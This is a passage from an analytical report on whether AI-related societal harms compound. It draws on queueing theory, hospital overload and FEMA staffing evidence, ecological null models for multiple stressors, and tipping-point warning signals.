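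The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Queues form below 100% utilisation only because arrivals and handling times vary. If every case took equally long to handle, the average time at 95% utilisation would be 10.5 service times instead of 20. If ten interchangeable workers shared one queue, raising their utilisation from 85% to 95% would increase the average time from 1.35 to 2.65 service times. That rise of 1.3 is still about double the sum of the separate effects, but the delay may be too short to harm anyone.

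The delay also depends on how long a surge lasts. At 95% utilisation, a queue with one worker needs roughly 1,500 service times for the average delay to settle at its new level. If each case takes an hour, that is about nine months of eight-hour working days, so a two-week surge would end long before the delay reached that level.

### When a backlog slows the people clearing it

In the simple queue, staff work at the same pace however many cases are waiting, so the office always recovers once the surge ends. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) drops that assumption to explain how a run of ordinary problems, each of which people know how to solve, can end in catastrophe. One of its cases is the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. Before the collision, the crew of one plane had to cope with a diversion, a limit on their working hours, a narrow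 runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages.

The model keeps a running total of unresolved interruptions, which rises as new ones arrive and falls as people resolve them. Stress is the pace people need to clear this total in the time they want, divided by their normal pace. If 15 interruptions are waiting, people want to clear them in a minute, and they normally manage ten a minute, stress is 1.5. As stress increases, the rate at which people resolve interruptions correctly first rises and then falls, because a little stress makes them work faster but too much makes them lose track and make mistakes.

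On the rising side of the hump, a growing pile makes people work faster, which shrinks the pile again, but on the falling side it slows them down, so the pile grows further and slows them down more. In one simulation, the arrival rate doubled for one minute and the system soon returned to normal. When the rate rose by 120% for one minute, the resolution rate fell below the normal arrival rate after about seven minutes and the system collapsed, long after the extra work had stopped arriving. This is a tipping point because removing the extra pressure does not restore the system.

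The model treats all interruptions alike, so two harms that each raised the workload by 60% in the same minute could together cause a collapse, even though the system would absorb either one alone. The shock needed to cause a collapse shrinks to nothing as the normal workload approaches the most that people can handle. In two simulations with the same average workload, the system survived the smaller fluctuations but collapsed after about an hour when they were twice as large. Even among runs with small fluctuations, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long record of coping is weak evidence of safety.

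Rudolph and Repenning built the model from case studies and psychological theory, and did not fit it to records from any organisation. The hump-shaped curve goes back to experiments in which researchers gave electric shocks to mice in a maze, and psychologists dispute how widely it holds. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for crises lasting minutes or hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find it. The model therefore fits a flight deck or a control room better than a court with a two-year backlog, though a court might still slow down under pressure for another reason, such as experienced staff leaving. The model also assumes that unresolved problems stay until someone deals with them. In a fraud centre, victims who give up reduce the backlog, which protects the office from collapse but leaves those victims without help.

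### Overload in hospitals

Hospitals record both their workload and their patients' deaths, so they are a good place to check whether overload does measurable harm. Kuntz and colleagues examined 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. For each day of a patient's first week, they recorded the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far and whether the patient died. Higher occupancy made no detectable difference to deaths up to about 92.5%, but deaths rose steeply above that level.

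Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of the 4,247 deaths they analysed, or about one in 54, to crowding. All 78 were among the 17% of patients whose departments had passed the threshold, and they made up one in seven deaths in that group. Kuntz and colleagues suggest that departments have several buffers, including empty beds, temporary nurses, postponed operations and staff willing to work harder, and that when these run out, staff cut corners and make more mistakes. The researchers also estimate that nearby hospitals could have prevented about a third of the 78 deaths by pooling their beds, since one hospital often has space when its neighbour is full.

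A threshold like this would make two moderate pressures much worse together than apart. Two surges that each raised occupancy from 85% to 90% would do no detectable harm separately, but together they would raise it to 95%, above the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 88.9% to 96.0%, so 90% may already be dangerous, or 95% may still be safe. Kuntz and colleagues call the threshold a tipping point, but they found a bend in a curve and did not test whether a department stayed dangerous after its occupancy fell again.

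Crowding could also raise the death rate among patients who remain in hospital without making their care worse, if departments send healthier patients home early. Kuntz and colleagues corrected for this in two ways and got similar results. In England, however, *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* found that differences in how long patients stayed mostly explained the link between full beds and deaths. Hospitals also differ too much for one threshold to suit all of them. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* set a separate cut-off for each of 102 Swiss hospitals, at the level of crowding exceeded on its busiest 15% of days. According to a review of earlier work in *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors*, nobody has run a prospective controlled study of bed occupancy.

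The Covid pandemic caused much larger surges. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, followed 144,116 Covid patients admitted between March and August 2020, of whom 17.6% died. They measured each hospital's surge each month by comparing its number of Covid patients, weighted by severity, with its bed capacity. Patients in hospitals with the greatest surges were about twice as likely to die as those in hospitals without a surge. Kadri and colleagues suggest that hospital strain may account for nearly one in four of the deaths. A later study of 620 hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021 put the share at about one in five, according to CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths*.

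Averages across hospitals hide much of this strain. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths* reports that 54% of the patients in the 2020 study were in the most heavily surging tenth of cases. Overloaded hospitals treat more people than quiet ones, so the typical patient is in a far more crowded hospital than the typical one. An analyst measuring spare capacity in a fraud centre should likewise average over reports as well as over days.

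How two surges combine depends on whether deaths rise steadily with occupancy or start to rise faster above a threshold. If deaths rise in a straight line, the effects of the two surges add up. The evidence from intensive care is mixed. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that survival at 40 days was stable at 81.0% up to about 70% occupancy of intensive care, then fell to 78.2% at 80% occupancy. It attributes 137 deaths to occupancy above 70%, with a plausible range from 27 to 242. By contrast, *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* estimated a continuous increase, with the risk of death 31% higher for every 100% rise in occupancy above pre-pandemic capacity.

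All these figures concern patients with the same disease that caused the surge. Covid would show a coupling between two harms only if it also made other illnesses deadlier, and two large studies disagree on whether it did. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* covered hospitals in Ontario and Alberta, Canada. As Covid cases mounted, the odds of death rose for Covid patients but not detectably for patients with five other conditions. In the United States, *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* compared deaths after major surgery before and during the first wave. Deaths increased more in hospitals with a very high Covid burden than in those with a low one, with an odds ratio of 1.38. The difference appeared in urgent and emergency operations but not in planned ones.

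The findings may disagree because some hospitals protected the patients they admitted by postponing other care. The harm would then have fallen on people who never reached a hospital, and a study of hospital patients would miss them. Whatever the reason, if the same virus can overload hospitals in two rich countries and produce a detectable coupling in only one, an analyst cannot assume that fraud and break-ins are coupled just because one office handles both.

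### A disaster agency with few people left to send

Separate disasters that overlap can use up nearly all of a response agency's spare capacity, as happened to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2024. Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the south-eastern states less than two weeks apart in September and October. FEMA sent 13,500 employees, the most in its history, some of them not fully trained for the work. By November, only 4% of the staff who provide FEMA's main support in the field were free to deploy, according to *FEMA Workforce* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

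FEMA had little slack even before the storms. It began the 2024 hurricane season with 17% of these staff available and the 2025 season with 15%, mainly because the others were already working on earlier disasters. (A GAO blog post gives 12% for 2025.) Recruitment was improving, though. In October 2023, 13 of the agency's 23 occupational groups had less than 70% of their target staff, and by 12 November 2024 only nine did. So in November 2024 FEMA was closer to full strength than a year earlier, but it had almost no staff left to deploy.

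A headcount cannot replace a measure of spare capacity, because it can include people who are already busy. In June 2026, FEMA (2026) said it had nearly 20,000 "trained and deployable personnel". GAO puts FEMA's total workforce that April at about 21,000. The 20,000 seems to count everyone who could deploy if they were free, but the agency still had 1,079 disaster declarations open at the start of June.

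GAO also describes how one disaster affects the response to another. When FEMA runs short of staff, it moves people from older disasters to urgent new ones, which can slow recovery in the older places. Work on older disasters can also take resources away from new ones. In early 2025 the agency cut its extra call-centre support by about half to concentrate on earlier disasters. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas that July, survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls.

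These accounts show that the disasters competed for staff, but GAO did not estimate how much additional loss this caused. After January 2025, the figures also reflect political decisions. More than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 financial year, 55% more than the year before, as the administration cut the federal workforce. The cuts also affected FEMA's backup force of volunteers from other agencies. FEMA expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, compared with 600 a year earlier, partly because those agencies had lost staff too. Other agencies that could help FEMA may also be busy with the same disasters. GAO (2025) found that the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency were also struggling with the growing number of disasters.

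### Shocks that return before recovery is complete

de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues (2020), in *Why we can no longer ignore consecutive disasters*, study events whose effects overlap in place and time because recovery from the earlier one is still under way. They find that more countries are suffering such disasters and that the effects can be distinctly different from those of a single event. Current models, in their view, cannot assess this risk properly.

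Whether a backlog clears depends on how often surges come. In the invented fraud centre described at the start, staff need four weeks after a two-week surge to clear the backlog, at 100 reports a day. If a surge begins every six weeks, they finish just as the next one starts. If one begins every five weeks, each surge adds 700 reports that they don't have time to clear, so after ten surges the backlog is 7,000 even at its lowest point. This happens because demand then averages 1,020 reports a day, and the centre can handle only 1,000.

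Some losses instead recover quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose that each scandal lowers public trust by 20 points and that half of the lost trust returns every year. With a scandal every year, the low point levels off at about 40 points below the original level. With one every two years, it levels off at about 27 points below. Repeated shocks therefore produce an endless decline in the earlier model but a lower, stable level in this one, so the analyst needs data on how recovery proceeds.

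Both examples assume that people learn nothing from one shock to the next, but there is some evidence that they do. *Surge effects and survival to hospital discharge in critical care patients* covered 26 hospitals in the western United States, where survival among Covid patients in intensive care rose from 60.0% to 67.6% within the first three months of the pandemic. The improvement remained after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* studied a large academic health system, where the odds of death were 2.64 times higher during the winter surge of 2020 than before it, but then returned to their earlier level. The overload there did not cause a lasting collapse like the one in Rudolph and Repenning's model, but it was not followed by any visible improvement either.

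Better treatment doesn't necessarily make hospitals more resistant to overload. Kadri and colleagues found that COVID-19 death rates fell over time, but the link between surges and deaths was stronger in June to August 2020 than in March to May, even though doctors had apparently learned a good deal about the disease by then and were using steroids more.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress passed a law that set out FEMA's duties more fully and created the volunteer force the agency now relies on for backup. The disaster led to a real gain in capacity, but twenty years later the force was shrinking. Repeated disasters have also worn out responders. GAO reported in 2020 that many had turned down deployments because of burnout or harsh conditions, and in 2023 that FEMA was struggling with burnout and staff departures, which the agency blamed partly on the year-round pace of work since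 the pandemic.

The time between shocks may determine which effect is stronger. Rudolph and Repenning point out that rethinking procedures takes people away from the queue, which is harmless when there is slack but can cause a collapse when there is none. They also warn that people who have always coped by working harder may learn to trust a method that fails beyond the tipping point. A model could let capacity grow after a shock only when utilisation is low enough to free staff for training and redesign. An analyst could estimate that growth by comparing how one institution handled two shocks of similar size, several years apart, when it was equally busy at the start of each.

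## Testing whether stressors add, multiply or cancel

To tell whether two harms make each other worse, an analyst needs to know how much damage they would do together if neither affected the other. Ecologists have worked on this problem for decades. In *Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (2024), Orr, Macaulay and colleagues found 2,396 experiments on combined pressures in fresh water alone.

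### Four groups and three predictions

The usual method is a *factorial experiment*. Researchers divide similar animals or tanks into four groups. The control group faces neither stressor, two groups face one each, and the last faces both. In *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, Madge Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a larger experiment with 64 artificial streams. Ecologists had added salt, slowed the current and added fine sediment, separately and in every combination. Extra salt and a slower current each reduced the number of young mayflies. When both were present, the drop was not detectably different from the sum of the separate drops.

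The sum of the stressors' separate effects is one possible *null model*, a rule for predicting the joint effect if the stressors do not interact. *Synergy* means more harm than the null model predicts, and *antagonism* means less. Ecologists commonly use three null models, and their predictions can differ greatly. Suppose that all the fish survive in the control tanks (*C* = 100%), 60% survive in warm water (*A* = 60%) and 50% survive a pesticide (*B* = 50%).

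| Null model | Survival with both stressors | Prediction | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | *A* + *B* − *C* | 10% | The two stressors kill different fish |
| Multiplicative | *A* × *B* / *C* | 30% | A fish's sensitivity to one stressor is unrelated to its sensitivity to the other |
| Dominance | the smaller of *A* and *B* | 50% | The same fish are sensitive to both stressors |

Now suppose that 20% of the fish survive both stressors. This result is antagonism under the additive model, which predicted 10%. It is synergy under the multiplicative model, which predicted 30%, and also under the dominance model.

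The predictions differ because a fish can die only once, and each prediction assumes a different number of fish are sensitive to both stressors. Out of 100 fish, warming alone kills 40 and the pesticide alone kills 50. If no fish is sensitive to both, the two together kill 90. If the sensitivities are unrelated, 40% of the 50 fish that the pesticide kills, or 20 fish, would also have died from the warming, so 70 die. If all 40 fish sensitive to warming are also sensitive to the pesticide, 50 die. A survival rate of 20% means that 80 died, which would happen if 10 fish were sensitive to both.

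So survival could fall anywhere between 10% and 50% without warming changing the pesticide's effect on any fish. A rate below 10% would mean that the combination killed fish that neither stressor would have killed alone. A rate above 50% would mean that warming protected some fish from the pesticide. Madge Pimentel and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning for choosing a null model, but point out that it works only for yes-or-no outcomes such as death, not for continuous ones such as growth.

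The additive model can also make impossible predictions. If warming cut survival to 40% and the pesticide cut it to 30%, the model would predict that −30% survive both, and every possible result would count as antagonism. To avoid this bias, *Reconciling Variability in Multiple Stressor Effects Using Environmental Performance Curves* replaces negative predictions with zero.

The multiplicative model has a different weakness. Its prediction depends on whether researchers count survivors or deaths. Suppose that 10% of fish die in the control tanks, 40% in warm water and 50% with the pesticide. Using survival, the model predicts that 60 × 50 / 90, or 33%, survive both stressors. Using deaths, it predicts that 40 × 50 / 10, or 200%, die. This could easily cause mistakes in research on AI harms, because most statistics on fraud and cyberattacks count losses and victims, and few count the people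 who were unharmed.

### Choosing the null model before seeing the data

A researcher who already knows that 20% of the fish survived can report either synergy or antagonism by choosing the null model that gives that answer, so the result is not evidence for either. Comparing noisy data with all three models also gives the researcher three chances of finding a deviation that is only due to luck.

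Researchers can also choose a model by accident. Many statistical methods work best when the data vary by similar amounts in every group, and ecologists often take logarithms to achieve this. But adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so a test for interaction on the logarithms uses the multiplicative model. Madge Pimentel and colleagues report, citing Griffen and colleagues (2016), that about a third of the marine studies in one well-known review took logarithms but discussed their results as if they had tested the additive model.

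Their solution is to make the two decisions separately. Researchers first choose a null model based on what they know about how the stressors work. They then fit whatever statistical model suits the data, use it to estimate the average outcome in each of the four groups, and compare those estimates with the null model.

Researchers should also fix the outcome measure in advance, because the same stressors can interact differently depending on what is measured. *Net effects of multiple stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Jackson, Loewen and colleagues, 2016) found that in freshwater experiments, 76% of results for animals' physical condition were antagonistic, while 63% of those for plant growth were synergistic. People who analyse AI harms may also have an interest in the result. An agency seeking a larger budget would benefit from finding synergy, and a company whose product contributes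 to the harm would benefit from finding none. Publishing the null model, outcome measure and study period beforehand would prevent either from later choosing the versions that suit it.

### How often ecologists find synergy

Synergy is common in these experiments but is not the usual result. Crain and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, combined 171 experiments on seas and coasts. Jackson and colleagues covered 88 papers on fresh water, with 286 measured responses. They based their main percentages on 230 of those responses to avoid counting similar measurements from one experiment twice. Both reviews used the additive null model.

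Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, later reclassified Crain's data because they disagreed with Crain and colleagues about cases in which one stressor helps and the other harms. Suppose one stressor alone raises a population by 1 unit and another alone lowers it by 1. The additive model predicts no change. If the population falls by half a unit, Crain and colleagues would call this synergy, because the outcome is worse than predicted. Piggott and colleagues call it antagonism, because the population is better off than with the harmful stressor alone.

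| Review | Synergistic | Antagonistic | Additive | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crain and colleagues, marine | 36% | 38% | 26% | no separate category |
| Piggott and colleagues, same data reclassified | 31% | 43% | 26% | no separate category |
| Jackson and colleagues, fresh water | 28% | 41% | 16% | 15% |

("Reversed" means that the joint effect went in the opposite direction from the sum of the separate effects.)

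Other reviews agree. *Interactions among ecosystem stressors and their importance in conservation* (Côté and colleagues, 2016) looked at four decades of ecological research and concluded that synergies are "(still) not the most prevalent type of interaction". *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* (Morris, Loewen and colleagues, 2022) compared all three null models on 296 experimental combinations of warming with another stressor. The effect of the stronger stressor alone usually best predicted their combined effect.

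Jackson and colleagues suggest several reasons why antagonism is so common in fresh water. One stressor may be so much stronger that the other adds nothing, as in the dominance model. Animals that survive one stressor may be better able to survive the next. Tolerant species may also fill the ecological roles of those that disappear, which would explain why the average interaction was antagonistic for measures such as growth and abundance but additive for the number of species.

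Counting results in this way ignores their size. Although Crain's review contains slightly more antagonistic results than synergistic ones, the average interaction across all experiments was synergistic. An official estimating the expected total harm needs the average, because a few strong synergies can outweigh many mild antagonisms. Crain and colleagues also found that adding a third stressor doubled the number of synergistic interactions. They took this as a sign that synergy may be quite common in nature, where more than two stressors usually occur together.

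The "additive" results are also partly a product of small samples. Jackson and colleagues counted a result as additive whenever the margin of error around the interaction included zero, so an experiment too small to detect an interaction would count as additive. Interactions are hard to detect because they depend on the averages of four groups, each with its own random error, while the effect of a single stressor depends on only two. If results vary equally within every group, detecting an interaction half the size of a single stressor's effect takes about eight times as many animals per group as detecting that effect, and about sixteen times as many in total because there are four groups instead of two.

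Most of this evidence comes from small, brief experiments. Orr and colleagues found that 79% of the freshwater experiments took place in laboratories and 40% lasted less than a week. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of 3,129 wild populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, each covering at least ten years. For each of six threats, such as pollution or disease, 78% to 89% of combinations with other threats were additive. The rest were antagonistic and none were synergistic, although a separate analysis of amphibians did find synergies.

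These figures depend on the method too. Capdevila and colleagues analysed the logarithm of population size, so the effects they call additive are multiplicative on the ordinary scale. If one threat shrinks a population by 10% a year and another by 20%, their model predicts a yearly decline of 28% with both, not 30%. Their estimates were also very uncertain, which makes "additive" the likely result. The records do not show how severe each threat was.

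Piggott and colleagues warn that antagonism can make repair harder. If 50% of fish survive the pesticide whether or not the water is warm, cooling the water saves no fish while the pesticide remains. With synergy, removing one stressor can help more than its effect alone would suggest. If only 5% survive both, cooling the water raises survival to 50%, a gain of 45 points, although warming alone lowers it by only 40. An official choosing which of two AI harms to reduce therefore needs to know how they interact, even if their joint harm is less than the sum of their separate harms.

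### When the number of stressors predicts the damage

An experiment with every combination of ten stressors would need 1,024 groups. Rillig and colleagues (2019), in *The role of multiple global change factors in driving soil functions*, avoided this by testing how many stressors were applied to the soil instead of which ones. The ten stressors included warming, drought, salt, microplastics and several pesticides. The researchers drew sets of these at random and applied each set to about 30 grams of soil (TheScienceBreaker, *How many factors of global change affect soils*).

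*Soil microbial responses to multiple global change factors as assessed by metagenomics* found that the more stressors the soil received, the more the soil and its microbes changed in a consistent direction, although the size of the change became harder to predict. Single stressors barely affected how long a drop of water took to soak in, but many together increased the time significantly.

This does not by itself show synergy. If each of ten stressors did 3 units of damage and the effects added up, all ten would do 30. A larger random set is also more likely to include one very harmful stressor. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of being in a set of one and a 50% chance of being in a set of five, so average damage would rise with the number of stressors even if a single stressor did all of it. A single harmful stressor cannot explain the result for water, because no stressor had much effect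 alone, but small separate effects adding up might.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of stressor matters as well. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Number and dissimilarity of global change factors influences soil properties and functions*, used a pool of twelve stressors and found that the soil's response also depended on how different the stressors were from each other. *Soil Biodiversity Supports Agroecosystem Services Under Multiple Global Change Factors* found that both the number of stressors and which ones were present affected how well farm soils functioned overall.

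Rillig, van der Heijden and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the number of stressors reduces soil ecosystem services worldwide*, looked for the same pattern outdoors, using two global soil surveys. They counted how many stressors at each site exceeded 75% of the highest level observed. Sites with more stressors above this threshold had less biodiversity and functioned less well. A survey cannot show that the stressors caused the damage, since places with many stressors may differ in other ways, such as a long history of intensive farming. The count is also crude, because a stressor at 76% of the maximum counts as much as one at 100%, while one at 74% doesn't count.

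An analyst could easily make a similar count for AI harms, recording how many kinds of harm were unusually high in each region and checking whether public services there performed worse. But the count would depend on how the analyst divided up the harms, as Bales admits of his own list of seven. Soil researchers face the same problem, since they could count herbicides and insecticides as one stressor or two. The count would also not help an official decide which harm to reduce first.

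### Applying the test to AI harms

To run a factorial test on the fraud and break-ins from the earlier examples, an analyst would need equivalents for the parts of the fish experiment. The closest equivalent to a fish tank is an office or a police district. No district is free of fraud and break-ins, so the control would have to be a district with usual levels of both. The dose could be the extra hours of work each harm adds per day. These hours are easier to measure than the amount of AI involved, because victims often cannot recognise AI. The response could be the time victims wait for help, the money they lose or the share of cases investigators solve.

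The right null model depends on the question. To find out whether fraud makes each break-in take more work to investigate, the analyst should measure hours of work and use the additive model, because the hours add up unless one harm changes the work the other requires. To find out whether the two harms delay each other by sharing staff, the analyst should measure waiting time. The additive model fits this question too, because the delays simply add up when separate teams handle the two harms.

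For waiting time, the test result can depend on how busy the office already is. In the queue described earlier, with one worker and 85% utilisation, a case takes 6.7 times as long as the work on it. Fraud alone or break-ins alone would raise this to 10, and both together would raise it to 20. The additive model predicts 13.3 and the multiplicative model 15, so the two stressors are synergistic under either model. At 50% utilisation, both predictions are so close to the true figure that researchers would probably report no interaction. Ecologists have also seen interactions change with the level of pressure. In *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, saltwater and nutrient pollution were synergistic when nutrient levels were fairly low and antagonistic when they were higher.

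Researchers can rarely run such a test on a society. They are not allowed to expose randomly chosen towns to fraud. Scammers can also phone people anywhere, so a surge in one district would probably reach the control districts too. And some institutions have no equivalent to compare them with. Britain, for example, has one national centre for reporting fraud and cyber crime, so researchers could only compare its queue with the same queue at other times.

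Randomising protection would be more acceptable. A government could give some police districts a tool that blocks scam calls, help others to fix vulnerable software, give a third group both, and leave the rest as they are until the trial ends. This is a factorial experiment in which researchers remove stressors instead of adding them. If the harms had been making each other worse, the two measures together would shorten waiting times by less than the sum of their separate effects, because removing either harm also removes the extra delay that the combination causes. In the busy queue above, removing either harm alone would cut the time from 20 to 10, a saving of 10, but removing both would cut it to 6.7, a saving of 13.3 rather than 20. The saving could also fall short because the measures overlap or interfere with each other, so researchers would need to check whether each reduced its own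 harm by the same amount with and without the other.

Another option is a *natural experiment*, in which events outside the researchers' control create similar groups. Suppose a voice-cloning tool adds regional languages one at a time, so fraud rises in some districts months before others. Suppose also that a flaw in a program that only some local firms use leads to a wave of break-ins. For a few months, some districts would have neither surge, some one and some both.

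The analyst could then compare the change in waiting times across the four groups of districts. If waiting times rose by 1 day in districts with neither surge, 4 days with fraud alone, 3 days with break-ins alone and 11 days with both, the additive model would predict a rise of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 days for districts with both. The remaining 5 days would be the estimated interaction. This assumes that, without the surges, waiting times would have changed by the same amount in every group, which the analyst can partly check by seeing whether the groups' waiting times moved together in the months before.

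Timing and geography are seldom random, however. AI tools may spread first in rich, well-connected cities, which may also have better-funded police. Districts may lend each other staff, so an overloaded district lengthens the queue in neighbouring ones and makes the control group look worse. And if a single AI release increases both fraud and break-ins everywhere at once, no district will have only one of them. The analyst could then measure the joint effect, but not calculate what any null model would have predicted.

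Where no clear natural experiment exists, an analyst could apply the method of Capdevila and colleagues to ordinary records. They estimated how wildlife populations changed under each combination of threats, allowing for similarities between nearby places and successive years. They then compared their model's predictions with and without the interaction terms. An analyst could do the same with police districts, but would need to record how severe each harm was, which the wildlife data did not include. Districts with more fraud may also differ in unrecorded ways, so this would be weaker evidence than a trial.

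The ecological percentages cannot replace such tests, because the mechanisms may differ. Much of the antagonism in ecology could arise because an animal can die only once. Some AI harms have a similar limit. A pensioner who has lost all their savings to one scam has nothing left for the next scammer to take, so total losses may be less than the sum of what each scam would have taken alone. Waiting time has no such limit, and when staff are nearly fully occupied, each extra case adds more delay than the last. The same two harms could therefore be antagonistic in the money that victims lose and synergistic in how long they wait for help.

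## Modelling tipping points and looking for warning signs

The overloaded fraud office in the earlier examples returns to normal once its staff have cleared the backlog, but beyond a tipping point it would not recover. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on a threshold of this kind. Ecologists have worked out how such thresholds can arise and have looked for signs that one is near.

### Two stable states under the same pressure

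Grazing land is a standard example. Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of grazing systems*, asked what makes a system of one kind of animal and the vegetation it eats stable. A single equation can describe the problem if the size of the herd is fixed. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, use this version, where *X* is the amount of vegetation:

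d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *cX*²/(*X*² + 1).

The left side is the rate at which vegetation changes. The first term on the right is growth. When vegetation is scarce, it grows in proportion to its amount, and growth slows to zero as *X* approaches *K*, the most that the land can support. The second term is what the animals eat. They eat little when plants are scarce and more as plants become common, but each animal can eat only so much, so consumption levels off at *c*, which is higher for a bigger herd.

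Suppose that *K* is 10 and *c* is 2.2. Growth then equals consumption when vegetation is at 0.57, 2.57 or 6.86. The middle value is unstable. Slightly above it, plants grow faster than the animals eat them, and vegetation rises to 6.86. Slightly below it, the herd eats faster than the plants grow. As vegetation shrinks, the same herd takes a larger share of what is left, so vegetation keeps falling until it reaches 0.57, where the remaining plants are too sparse to find easily. Vegetation would recover from a drought that cut it from 6.86 to 3, but a drought that cut it to 2 would leave the land nearly bare, even if the herd stayed the same size.

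The land can also collapse because the herd slowly grows. The table shows the level at which vegetation settles for several values of *c*.

| Grazing pressure *c* | Vegetation if pressure has risen from a low level | Vegetation if pressure has fallen from a high level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.68 |
| 2.2 | 6.9 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Vegetation collapses when *c* passes 2.60 but recovers only when *c* falls below 1.79, about 31% lower. Between those values, whether vegetation is dense or sparse depends on its history, which is called *hysteresis*. The gap exists because the herd eats a larger share of sparse vegetation than of dense vegetation, so sparse vegetation can grow back only when the herd is smaller.

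With hysteresis, two stressors can together cause a lasting collapse that neither would cause alone. Suppose *c* is 2.2 and two new herds would each add 0.25. Either herd alone would lower vegetation from 6.86 to 6.07, so the additive model predicts 5.28 for both. With both herds, *c* is 2.7 and vegetation falls to 0.42. Removing one or both herds afterwards does not restore the vegetation, because *c* falls no lower than 2.2, which is not low enough for recovery.

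The same pattern can have another cause. Rietkerk and van de Koppel (1997) looked at the soil of dry grasslands, where water or nutrients limit plant growth. Where plants are sparse, poorer growing conditions could reduce growth below what grazing animals eat. A modeller who finds two stable states therefore has to find out which feedback causes them, because the remedy depends on it.

In an institution, *X* might be the number of experienced investigators, who train newcomers, and *c* the pressure that drives experienced investigators to leave. The system could have two stable states only if, over at least part of the range of *X*, each remaining investigator became more likely to leave as the team shrank. Rudolph and Repenning's model of people overwhelmed by interruptions has a similar feedback, but a modeller would need evidence that it occurs in the office being modelled.

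### Slow recovery as a warning

Vegetation can look healthy just before it collapses. At *c* = 2.6 it stands at 5.0, half the maximum the land can support, yet a further rise in *c* of less than 1% would destroy it. The speed of recovery changes more visibly. At *c* = 1, half of a small loss grows back in 0.9 time units, but at *c* = 2.6 this takes 18. This *critical slowing down* happens because growth and consumption almost cancel out over a wide range of *X* near the threshold, so there is little net growth to restore the vegetation.

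People can rarely disturb a real system on purpose to time its recovery, but weather and other accidents disturb it constantly. Let *yₙ* be the distance from the normal level at the *n*th measurement. Scheffer and colleagues describe the fluctuations with

*yₙ₊₁* = *ayₙ* + *σεₙ*,

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, *εₙ* is a random number and *σ* sets the size of new disturbances. As recovery slows, *a* approaches 1. Successive measurements become more alike, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. Disturbances also pile up, because new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. The variance is *σ*²/(1 − *a*²), so it roughly quadruples if *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In a simulation by Scheffer and colleagues, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 at *c* = 1 to 0.90 at *c* = 2.6, and the standard deviation rose almost sixfold.

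These signals do not prove that a tipping point is near. Scheffer and colleagues note that they can also appear, more weakly, before a threshold that the system can cross in both directions. The simple queue described earlier has no second stable state, but it also recovers more slowly as it fills up. The variance of the number of cases in the office increases tenfold when utilisation rises from 85% to 95%. An analyst who saw this in a fraud office would be right to worry about delays but would have no evidence that they were irreversible.

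### How the signals have performed

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes the best evidence that the signals can work, an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the lake's food web, and they monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. However, the change was already under way when the signals appeared, and one pair of lakes is too few to estimate how often the signals would give a false alarm.

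Researchers have also searched old records for signals before known collapses. Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes in one analysis. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* why such a search can mislead. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing was pushing it towards a threshold. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. Many of these runs showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand, because a population falls to the critical size by chance only when many losses occur in quick succession. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have concluded that the signals predicted them.

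The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. In a large population several innocent people may match, so a match alone does not prove guilt. A warning system for public offices would have a similar problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 offices are heading for collapse, and that a signal appears in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 offices with a signal, or 17%, would collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends calculating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms for each data set before relying on a signal. It also found that detection can be difficult even under favourable assumptions.

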